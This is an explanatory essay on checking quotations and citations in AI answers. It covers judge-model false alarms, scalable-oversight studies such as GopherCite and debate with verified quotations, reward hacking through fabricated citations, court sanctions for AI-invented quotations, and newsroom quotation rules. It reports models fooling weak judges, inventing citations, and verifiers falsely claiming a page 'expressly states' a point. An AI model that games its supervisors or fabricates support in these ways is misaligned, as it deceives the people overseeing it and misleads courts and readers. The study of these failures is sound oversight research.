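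In the clinical study, which is more recent, two of the authors independently assessed 70 claims without seeing the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the claims and the other on 88.6%. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. Of the 40 claims it had flagged, one author considered four fully supported and the other considered six. The judge was therefore too strict more often than too lenient, but 30 claims are too few to show that it almost never misses an unsupported one.

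Other judges gave different totals. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims with exact quotations, DeepSeek's model rated 73.5% as fully supported, GPT-5 mini rated 67.6% and Grok 4.3 rated 53.6%. All three judges scored Claude Opus 5 far below GPT-5.4, so that ranking is much more reliable than any single percentage.

### How many flags are false alarms

Between 10% and 15% of the judge's flags in the clinical study were false alarms, but this share depends on how many claims really lack support. Let *u* be the share of claims without full support, *d* the share of those that the judge flags, and *a* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. Then

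share of flags that are false alarms = *a*(1 − *u*) ÷ (*a*(1 − *u*) + *du*)

If the 10–15% figure holds for GPT-5.4's answers, the judge wrongly flagged about 3% to 4% of that model's supported claims. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims from a model like GPT-5.4 and 1,000 from a much better one, assuming a judge that wrongly flags 4% of supported claims and catches every unsupported one.

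| | 240 unsupported claims | 20 unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 240 | 20 |
| False alarms | 4% of 760 ≈ 30 | 4% of 980 ≈ 39 |
| All flags | 270 | 59 |
| Share that are false alarms | 11% | 66% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but two-thirds of its flags in the second are wrong. As models get better at supporting their claims, people who review the flags will find fewer real problems and may start to ignore the flags. Automatically deleting flagged claims would remove 39 good claims along with 20 bad ones. Using a flag to trigger a search for a better quotation is safer, because a false alarm then only uses some computing time and perhaps makes the quotation longer.

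Judging support also takes far more computation than searching a source for an exact quotation, which takes almost none. Zhang and colleagues ran their judge on each claim at least three times and took the majority verdict, which meant at least 1,935 requests for Opus 5's 645 claims with exact quotations. With five retrieved passages, Qian and colleagues' method can need 12 requests to the language model for one answer, not counting the entailment checks: one for the draft, five to test whether each passage is useful, five to answer from each passage and one for the final version.

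## Quotations as evidence for a supervisor who has not read the source

All the checks described so far assume that a person or program can go back to the source, but often that won't happen. A manager may have an afternoon to approve a summary of a 400-page contract, and a small model that scores thousands of answers an hour can't read every document behind them. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how a person or a weaker model can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

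An exact quotation lets the supervisor see what the source says without relying on the AI's account of it. If an AI merely states that naps reduce nurses' errors, the supervisor has only the AI's word for it. If the AI quotes the hospital report and software finds the quoted line there, the supervisor can read the report's own wording, including the "may" and the "15%" that the AI's statement left out. The supervisor still has to trust the report, and also that the AI chose a fair passage, which is much harder to check than whether the quotation is exact.

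### How DeepMind trained GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early attempt to train a model for this kind of supervision. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had it write a short claim, then the title of a web page, then a quotation from that page. They started from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and repeated the following cycle several times:

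1. The model answered questions in this format, using pages from Google Search. In the first cycle, it had only a few examples to imitate.
2. Paid raters compared pairs of answers. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better answer.
3. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on answers that were both plausible and supported.
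4. They trained a smaller "reward model" on about 33,000 of the comparisons to predict which answer a rater would prefer.
5. They used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, and subtracted a penalty if the quotation was missing, too short or not in the source.

The raters were in much the same position as a supervisor who hasn't read the source. Their instructions warned them that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model, told them the quotations were genuine, and forbade them to look anything up.

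GopherCite could also write up to 64 answers to a question and show the user only the one that the reward model scored highest. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| | Factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, highest-scoring answer | 80.0% | 57.9% |
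| After reinforcement learning, highest-scoring answer | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Reference answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5% | |

Choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. With only 115 factual questions and 121 requests for explanations, differences of about five points could be chance.

GopherCite also used the reward model's score to decide when to decline, replying "I don't know" if even its best answer scored below a threshold. When it declined the 30% of questions whose best answers scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. For a supervisor with little time, this filtering may be as useful as the quotations.

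### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher, which gave no quotations, scored 21.2% on the second measure, so learning to quote hardly raised that score.

When GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation was real, and raters accepted it as support. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation encourages this mistake. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a model that must quote has nothing to quote for the true answer. The same model correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because there are articles that debunk the myth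 that they use only 10%.

Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. One of the paper's examples is "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. Another is a claim about the share of Wikipedia's plant articles that contain the word "foam". A supervisor who insists on a quotation for every claim will either miss claims like these or get quotations that only seem to support them.

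The paper also warns about cherry-picked evidence, such as a quotation from one study when several others failed to replicate it. GopherCite's training did little to prevent this. The reward model received the quotation without the rest of the page, so it couldn't distinguish a fair selection from an unfair one. When two answers were both good, the raters' instructions recommended choosing the one with shorter evidence, and the easiest way to shorten a quotation is to cut the qualification at the end. Menick and colleagues suggested adding an opponent that looks for quotations against the claim.

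### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens and debate a question about it. One copy argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. The judge, a person or another copy of the model, saw the arguments but not the story.

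The debaters could put passages in quotation tags. A program then searched the story for each passage, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and labelled it verified or unverified. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser and could ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Both versions had three rounds. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per round and the adviser up to 300, so judges read at most 900 words of argument in either version.

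| Correct judgements | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with access to the story | 92.5% | about 89% or more |

People who saw only a few hundred words of debate did nearly as well as people who had the whole story. (The 89% comes from earlier research on a wider set of questions, and the ones in this experiment were probably easier for someone with the text.)

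The comparison with an unaided judge needs some care because, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* notes, a judge without the text has less information than one who hears a debate about it.

The paper (2025) therefore calls the unaided judge a weak baseline. The single adviser is a fairer baseline because that adviser had also read the story and had as many words to use.

Even this comparison may overstate the advantage of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. But ordinary assistants don't deliberately defend a wrong answer half the time, so their users should do better than the 54% and 78% in the table.

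### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with model judges who saw either the experts' arguments without quotations or quotations from the story without arguments. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with quotations alone, clearly better than with both, because adding arguments to the quotations mostly helped the expert who was wrong. The order was the same for debates and for single advisers.

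This is some of the strongest evidence for verbatim quotation, but it comes from a task that favours quotation. The judge only had to choose between two finished answers, whereas someone who asks an open question also needs the AI to write a conclusion. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read. Even so, 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

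The labels were useless until they affected the model judge's decisions. Khan and colleagues tested this by taking finished debates on 150 questions and relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. With their early instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, so it was giving unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. They then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to be strict. After that, its accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were.

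The second result means a strict judge depends heavily on the matching program. If the program rejects a genuine quotation over a stray hyphen, the honest side loses credit. A system could delete unverified quotations before the judge sees them, so that it does not rely on the judge to follow instructions, but the matching program would then have to be even more reliable.

### Why an opponent exposes selective quotation

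Human judges in the main experiment made 161 mistakes, and Khan and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that didn't. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if none came, the judge could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or the story contained none.

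An opponent makes silence more informative. Let *m* be the chance that the first side has left out a decisive contrary passage, and *f* the chance that an opponent would find and quote such a passage if it existed. If no contrary quotation appears, the chance that the selection is misleading is

*m*(1 − *f*) ÷ (*m*(1 − *f*) + 1 − *m*)

Suppose *m* is 50%. With a single adviser who never volunteers contrary evidence, *f* is zero and the chance stays at 50%. With an opponent who finds the passage 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 17%. With one who finds it 30% of the time, the chance is still about 41%.

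Khan and colleagues stress that their results hold only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without verification, the side with the wrong answer could invent a contrary passage, and the judge would have no way to tell.

An opponent can also help with claims that no quotation can prove, such as the claim that no US president was an AI researcher. One counterexample would refute that claim, so if a capable opponent searches and finds none, the supervisor has some reason to accept it.

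### Where an opponent isn't enough

The commonest problem in the debates that human judges got wrong was poor evidence from the side with the right answer, which contributed to 67% of the mistakes. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, and the debater didn't quote it. In 26% of the mistakes, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences from the text. (A single mistake could have several causes.)

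Quoting evidence spread over many passages soon uses up the word limit. Quoting all 20 ward results from the hospital report, at 15 words each, would take 300 words. That would fill two of a debater's three turns and leave no room in them for argument. The opponent could give the total in one sentence, but a judge without the report couldn't count the wards to check it. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for a scientific question where the evidence is a whole body of published research.

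Longer arguments are not an easy solution, because model judges tend to prefer them even when they are worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions before a weaker judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining some points properly.

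The opponent also has to be better than the judge at spotting errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Where criticism helped, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a system may not need a full debate.

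In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

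None of these three 2026 experiments gave the debaters a hidden text to quote from. They support the idea that an opponent can help, but they don't retest an opponent combined with verified quotations. People scored 57.6%, far below the 88% in the story experiment. The lack of verifiable evidence may be one reason, but the questions and judges also differed.

### Rewards for looking well supported

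A supervisor's verdicts often become training data. If the supervisor can't tell good support from support that only looks good, training will encourage whichever is easier to produce. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

Whether people reward text for looking well supported seems to depend on who is judging and what they are reading. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compared answers from AI systems that search the web, an irrelevant citation improved an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as a supporting one (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that literature reviews with more citations got higher scores, even when they discussed each reference only briefly.

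Other studies found more careful judges. Users of *SciArena* (2025), who compare answers about scientific literature, favoured citations that supported the text and marked down irrelevant ones. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Training on ratings from the general public is therefore probably riskier than training on ratings from people who know the literature.

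Citations may sway model judges too. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding citations to claims in prompts raised seven models' rate of hallucination, whether the citations were real or invented. They didn't test the models as judges of other models' answers, but a judge with this weakness would be easy to exploit.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct study of how training affects citations. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and please raters. Across 12 models, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before this further training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. A simple program that scored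 answers using only surface features of their citations gave the further-trained models' answers the higher score 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

That would be expected if training had rewarded answers for looking scholarly, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Further-trained models do what users ask, and a model asked for sources it doesn't know may make some up. Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be greatest where models had the most reason to make things up, and it wasn't. The paper's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

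Requiring exact quotations prevents the crudest form of cheating, because a text search will expose an invented sentence. The model can still learn to choose passages that make its answer look good. Khan and colleagues found a related effect without any training. They had expert models write several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. When a single expert advised the judge, choosing from more arguments made the judge less accurate, but when two experts debated, more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate.

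Kenton and colleagues found the same contrast during training. With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and it fell much less after the peak with a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. These were mathematics problems, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with quotations.

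The direction of the judge's mistakes also matters for training. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a bad answer reinforces such answers, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. If so, a judge that is slightly too strict, like the one in the clinical study, would be a nuisance to human reviewers but fairly safe for training. With a judge that is much too strict, the model might learn to make only claims that barely differ from its quotations.

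GopherCite's reward model was given only the quotation because that was all its users would see. This is a sensible way to test whether a quotation is enough to convince a reader, but the judge used in training can be given more of the source than the reader gets. A developer could score each answer twice, once from the quotation alone and once with the surrounding pages, and reward only answers that pass both. The second score would take more computation, but it could penalise a quotation that leaves out a qualification such as "but only in the first week", an omission the first score can't detect.

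## Quotation and citation rules in law

A judge reading a legal brief is in much the same position as the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. Each side quotes earlier decisions that help its case, the judge may not have read them, and the other side gains by showing that a quotation is wrong. Lawyers have worked this way for generations, and American lawyers have detailed rules that make quotations quicker to check.

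### Why the exact words matter

The exact wording of a statute can decide a dispute. One issue in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) was whether a trial judge could consider the defendants' second request for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. The statute begins "A party shall not move for summary judgment" and goes on to bar repeat requests on issues the court has already rejected, unless there are new facts or new law. The plaintiff argued that the judge therefore had no power to consider the second request. The Court of Appeal rejected her argument because California's Supreme Court had already held that the statute restricts the parties and not the court. A paraphrase such as "repeat requests are not allowed" would have omitted this distinction.

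Contracts work similarly. Courts often read ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it, so a single unclear phrase can determine who pays.

The other side therefore has a strong motive to check, and sometimes a financial one. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

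### What each rule saves the checker

Most American lawyers follow the Bluebook, a citation manual edited by law students. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) explains the Bluebook format with the example of *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision by a federal court in New York. After the case name comes "217 F.R.D. 309, 322", which means that the decision starts on page 309 of volume 217 of a series abbreviated F.R.D. and that the supporting passage is on page 322. The court and the year follow in parentheses.

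The table shows the main rules, with examples from the invented report on naps where possible.

| Rule | Example | Step it makes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Give the page of the supporting passage | 217 F.R.D. 309, **322** | Finding the passage |
| Put changed or added words in brackets | "may cut [drug] errors by 15%" | Comparing the wording |
| Mark omitted words with an ellipsis | "A nap … may cut medication errors" | Comparing the wording, and knowing where to read the context |
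| Note any added emphasis | "*may* cut medication errors" (emphasis added) | Comparing the wording |
| Use a signal to show how an authority bears on the point | *see*, *cf.*, *but see* | Judging support |

Some courts insist on page numbers in citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard citations without them. But a page number only helps someone whose copy has the same pages, and for many American decisions only the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers. In Canada, where a free database covers all the courts, one tribunal called checking whether a case exists "a simple search".

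Brackets and ellipses show where a writer changed a quotation, but they don't make the change fair. A lawyer may replace a party's name with "[the defendant]" to turn a ruling about one person into a general principle. Someone quoting the nap report could likewise widen its claim by replacing "night nurses in Norwegian hospitals" with "[nurses]", though the brackets would show readers where to look. Metzler (2017) points out in *Cleaning Up Quotations* that the Bluebook has no rule against using an ellipsis to remove the word "not" and leaves that to lawyers' professional duty to be honest with the court.

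Signals in legal citations show how an authority bears on a point. A citation without a signal means that the authority states the point itself. *See* means that the point follows from the authority, *cf.* that the authority supports it by analogy, and *but see* that the authority goes against it. The difference between no signal and *see* resembles the one between paraphrased and entailed answers. Most AI answers have no equivalent, and a citation number looks the same whether the source states the claim or only implies it. A signal is only the writer's opinion, but a checker can use it to decide whether to look for a statement or work through an inference.

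### The dispute over "(cleaned up)"

These marks accumulate when a court quotes a decision that itself quotes an earlier one. In an invented example, an early decision contains the sentence "The tenant must, if the landlord asks within a week, pay one month's rent". A second court quotes part of it, and a lawyer then quotes the second court.

| Style | What the lawyer writes |
|---|---|
| Traditional | "A tenant who leaves early 'must … pay [the landlord] one month's rent.'" *Second Case* (alterations in original) (quoting *First Case*). |
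| Cleaned up | "A tenant who leaves early must pay the landlord one month's rent." *Second Case* (cleaned up). |

Metzler, an appellate lawyer, proposed the second style on Twitter in March 2017. He argues that the second court adopted the words as its own, so they carry that court's authority whatever it changed. The extra marks distract readers without helping them judge the quotation. The style shortens one of his real examples from 70 words to 52. "(cleaned up)" signals that the quotation has a history, which readers can still find by looking up the second case. By the end of March 2018, the label had appeared in more than 150 judicial opinions.

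Robinson, in *Teaching Law Students Not to Make a Mess of (cleaned up)*, replies that the marks are useful warnings. In the example, the ellipsis shows where the condition about the landlord's request was, but the cleaned-up version doesn't show where anything is missing. Robinson adds that lawyers have begun to use the label for their own alterations, which Metzler's rule doesn't allow. The label first appeared in a US Supreme Court decision in 2021, with a quotation that, according to Robinson, turned a distinction into a definition.

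Defenders are right that a dishonest lawyer could mislead readers under the old rules too, but the marks also help readers catch honest mistakes. They matter most when the first case comes from a higher court, because a lower court can't remove a condition by leaving it out of a quotation.

The Bluebook's editors eventually compromised by letting practising lawyers make the same alterations if they add "(citation modified)", according to The Bluebook's *Twenty-Second Edition Information*. *Cleaned Up Quoted Quotes and The Bluebook* cites an insider's account that the editors still forbid the practice in scholarship and chose a new label partly because one of the journals involved didn't want to use Metzler's.

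An AI system could offer both styles by showing the clean version and revealing the alterations when the reader clicks on it. Robinson notes that a link to the source takes readers to the passage but doesn't help them compare the wording. Software could also make that comparison, but to match a cleaned-up quotation, it would have to strip the brackets, ellipses and inner quotation marks from the source too.

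### Fabricated quotations in court

All these rules assume that the writer started from a real passage. In *Noland*, the plaintiff's opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, and AI tools had fabricated 21 of them. Most of the cases were real, but the quoted words weren't in them. The court fined her lawyer $10,000.

One of the invented quotations concerned the statute on summary judgment. The trial judge had allowed the defendants' second request partly because the first had failed on a technicality. The brief attributed this sentence to a real case: "This policy applies even when the prior motion was denied on procedural grounds". The quotation would have been very useful to the plaintiff, but the case doesn't mention summary judgment.

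The plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Mixon in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, but the brief still contained false quotations. The defendants' lawyers had a motive to check it, but they apparently noticed nothing until the court raised the matter. The court cited this when it declined to make the plaintiff's lawyer pay them as well.

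In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a federal government lawyer said that he had accidentally saved over his draft and used AI to catch up. He filed the result the next day, a week before the deadline, without checking the quotations. The plaintiff pointed out that several were false. The lawyer first called this a clerical error, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him about the errors one by one. He lost his job, and the judge publicly reprimanded him in May 2026.

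One of his misquotations is an example of paraphrase drift inside quotation marks. The brief quoted an appeal court as holding that review "is limited to" the record "before the agency". The AI had dropped the word "typically" before "limited to" and left out the same passage's explanation of why courts often look beyond the record in environmental cases.

The judge found that the brief's legal arguments were valid, so the lawyer could have made the same points without the false quotations. He was still responsible for the quotations. Courts punish unfaithful citations even when the claims they support are true.

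Penalties vary widely. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a federal court in Oregon fined one lawyer $15,500 under a formula for fake citations and quotations and also dismissed the clients' claims.

By June 2026, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing every year. The true total must be higher, because some go unnoticed. They also gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked whether the cited cases existed under the names given. About 25% of citations failed this check with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, so there was more to check.

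### Why a misdescribed case is harder to catch

Anyone with the text of a decision can search it for a quotation. In *Noland*, the court rejected a quotation by noting that the words "frivolous", "unfair" and "tactics" appear nowhere in the cited case.

When a real case is cited for a ruling it doesn't contain, the error is harder to spot. In *Fivehouse*, the government claimed in its brief, without quotation marks, that an appeal court had upheld a refusal to consider outside evidence. To reject the claim, the judge had to establish what the appeal court's decision was about and that it contained no such ruling. A failed text search proves very little, because the decision might support the claim in different words or by analogy.

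A careless or dishonest writer can easily respond to a false quotation by just removing the quotation marks. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured the difference by inserting errors into excerpts from real briefs and giving AI models search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though each differed from the original by only a word or two. It found 83.2% of the misdescribed cases and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, but only 40.8% of its flags were real errors. For Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, 76.1% of flags were real errors, but it found fewer of the errors overall (62.8%, against 84.4%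 for GPT-5).

Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database the models searched. It lacked 132 of the genuine citations, of which GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash about two-thirds.

### Models that accept the wrong page

Missing page numbers explain some of the failures on wrong pages, but Verma's study suggests that they aren't the whole explanation. Verma gave every model the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation had no page number. The model then had to judge whether the text supported the point in the original paragraph.

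The citations came from court opinions and lawyers' briefs. Verma corrupted correct ones in three ways:

- replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case
- replaced it with another case cited in the same document (for court opinions only)
- kept the case and changed only the page number

The table gives results for court opinions from six of the 14 model configurations. A false alarm is a correct citation that the model rejected. The last two columns show the results when Verma told the models to check the specific page and any quoted words, and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched.

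| Model | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page caught, told to check | False alarms, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
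| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Nearly every model caught nearly every unrelated case, but even the best caught only about three in five wrong pages. Results on briefs were better, at 52% to 83%. The models tended to accept any page on the right topic, so supplying the source text is not enough to ensure that they catch wrong citations.

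Verma concludes that the extra instructions made the models flag more citations in general without making them better at telling good citations from bad. This fits the results for most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate for wrong pages rose by 15 percentage points while its false alarm rate rose by only one.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations have the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would catch about 30 of them and raise 124 false alarms. With the extra instructions, it would catch 37 and raise 185, so a lawyer would have to look into 61 more false alarms to find seven more errors. With Opus 4.6, the extra instructions would catch about eight more errors and raise only nine or ten more false alarms.

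The test is somewhat artificial. A wrong page number is often a minor error, because the right passage may be only a few pages away, but a case that doesn't support the point anywhere can mislead a court. Some of the substituted pages may have supported the point by chance. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so the models may have done slightly better than the table suggests.

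The models' errors on verbatim quotations are harder to excuse. Most of the paragraphs with a changed page number included quoted words, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the page it was given. One paragraph quoted a court's remark that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that wasn't on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, its explanation falsely claimed that the page "expressly states" the point, or something similar, so a lawyer who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

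The extra instructions raised GPT-5's detection rate by 14.1 percentage points where there was a quotation and 10.5 where there wasn't. An ordinary text search would have caught almost all the missing quotations without a model, so a citation checker should run that search first.

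## Quotation rules in journalism and scholarship

Lawyers mostly quote written documents, so a text search can expose a false quotation. Journalists often quote speech, and the only record may be a long recording or a page of notes. News organisations therefore have rules about what reporters may put in quotation marks. Scholars work mainly from written sources, but in many fields they paraphrase far more than they quote. Researchers have measured how often the cited source fails to support the paraphrase.

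### What reporters may change

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has one of the strictest rules. Its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) bars journalists from altering a quotation, even to correct its grammar. They can paraphrase an ungrammatical or unclear quotation if the paraphrase is "completely true to the original quote". If the quotation is too unclear to paraphrase accurately, they leave it out.

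Other organisations allow small changes. Reuters' *Standards & Values* describes quotations as "sacrosanct" but lets reporters delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same. Correcting a grammatical error may also be acceptable, but rewording a whole phrase is not. The Canadian Press lets reporters correct slips of grammar, remove "um" and "ah", and fix typing errors in emails. STU Writing Centre's *Using Sources in Journalism* adapts these rules for students.

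Reporters can easily stretch such exceptions. Indiana University Media School's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* describes a *Philadelphia Inquirer* rule that allowed minor corrections when a valuable quotation would otherwise confuse readers or make the speaker look foolish. An *Inquirer* reporter called it "a rule cited to alter many quotes". Corrections can also be unfair. CJF's *Cleaning quotes* raises the question of why a reporter who tidies up a premier's sentence wouldn't tidy up a fisherman's.

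Standards used to be looser. According to *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times article, members of Congress in the 1950s would often explain how they had voted and trust the reporter to write a statement for them. Tape recorders and television cameras changed that. The article also traces a famous baseball quotation to Leo Durocher, who reportedly pointed at a rival manager and said, "He's a nice guy, and he's in last place". Newspapers changed this to "Nice guys finish last", which is a better line but turns a remark about one man into a general rule, much as AI summaries make general claims out of single trials.

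Quoting only part of a statement is risky even when every word is right. Ward, in *Quotations*, gives the example of a president who says "I will go to war … but only if necessary". A report that quotes only the first five words is badly misleading. Reuters requires quotations to represent what the speaker is saying, which nobody can confirm without the rest of the interview.

Lawyers mark changes to a quotation with brackets, but Perlman, in *Quotus interruptus*, recommends ending the quotation early. In one of her examples, a reporter quotes a baseball player as saying "when I got called up (from the minors)". Perlman moves the last three words outside the quotation marks, so readers can see that they are the reporter's. An AI could do the same, and software could then find its quotation with a plain text search.

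AP and Reuters both tell reporters to describe a smile or gesture that affects how readers should take a remark, but an AI working from a transcript usually has no record of it. Reuters also warns against translating a published quotation back into the speaker's language. If a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a French version made from the English text will almost certainly differ from the politician's words. An AI that answers in French from an English article could easily make this mistake.

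### The Masson case

Newsroom rules are stricter than American libel law. The leading libel case concerned Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for *The New Yorker*, and her 1983 articles quoted him at length. Masson sued, claiming that she had invented or distorted several of the quotations. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) compares six passages with more than 40 hours of taped interviews. None of the six appears on the tapes as Malcolm published it.

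| Published version | Closest match on the tapes | Could a jury find a material difference? |
|---|---|---|
| To two senior colleagues, he was "like an intellectual gigolo" | He was "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; elsewhere, he mentioned "great parties" at the house | Yes, but this was a closer question |
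| He chose his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| Of a remark that psychoanalysis was sterile: "I don't know why I put it in" | "I really believe it" | Yes |
| Analysts would call him "the greatest analyst who ever lived" after Freud | No other analyst shared his position: "it's me alone" | Yes |
| When the head of the archives asked him to keep quiet because it was "the honorable thing", he "had the wrong man" | The same exchange, but silence would also let him "save face" and perhaps get his job back | Yes |

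As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm had published a damaging falsehood and either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. They disputed whether deliberately changing a speaker's words is enough to show this. An appeals court had protected altered quotations as long as they were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Masson argued that any change beyond correcting grammar and syntax should count as a falsehood.

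The Supreme Court rejected both positions. It held that an altered quotation is false only if the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The Court found the appeals court's test too loose because readers take quotation marks to mean they are reading the speaker's words and can draw their own conclusions. If journalists could put their interpretations in quotation marks, readers could not tell those interpretations from what the speaker said.

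The Court had reasons for not demanding perfect transcription. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said. Even those who have a tape must add punctuation, cut rambling passages and sometimes correct an obvious slip, such as a wrong name. The Court also saw no workable way to separate grammatical corrections from other changes except by their effect on meaning. Finally, libel law compensates people for damage to their reputation, and a change that leaves the meaning intact doesn't damage it.

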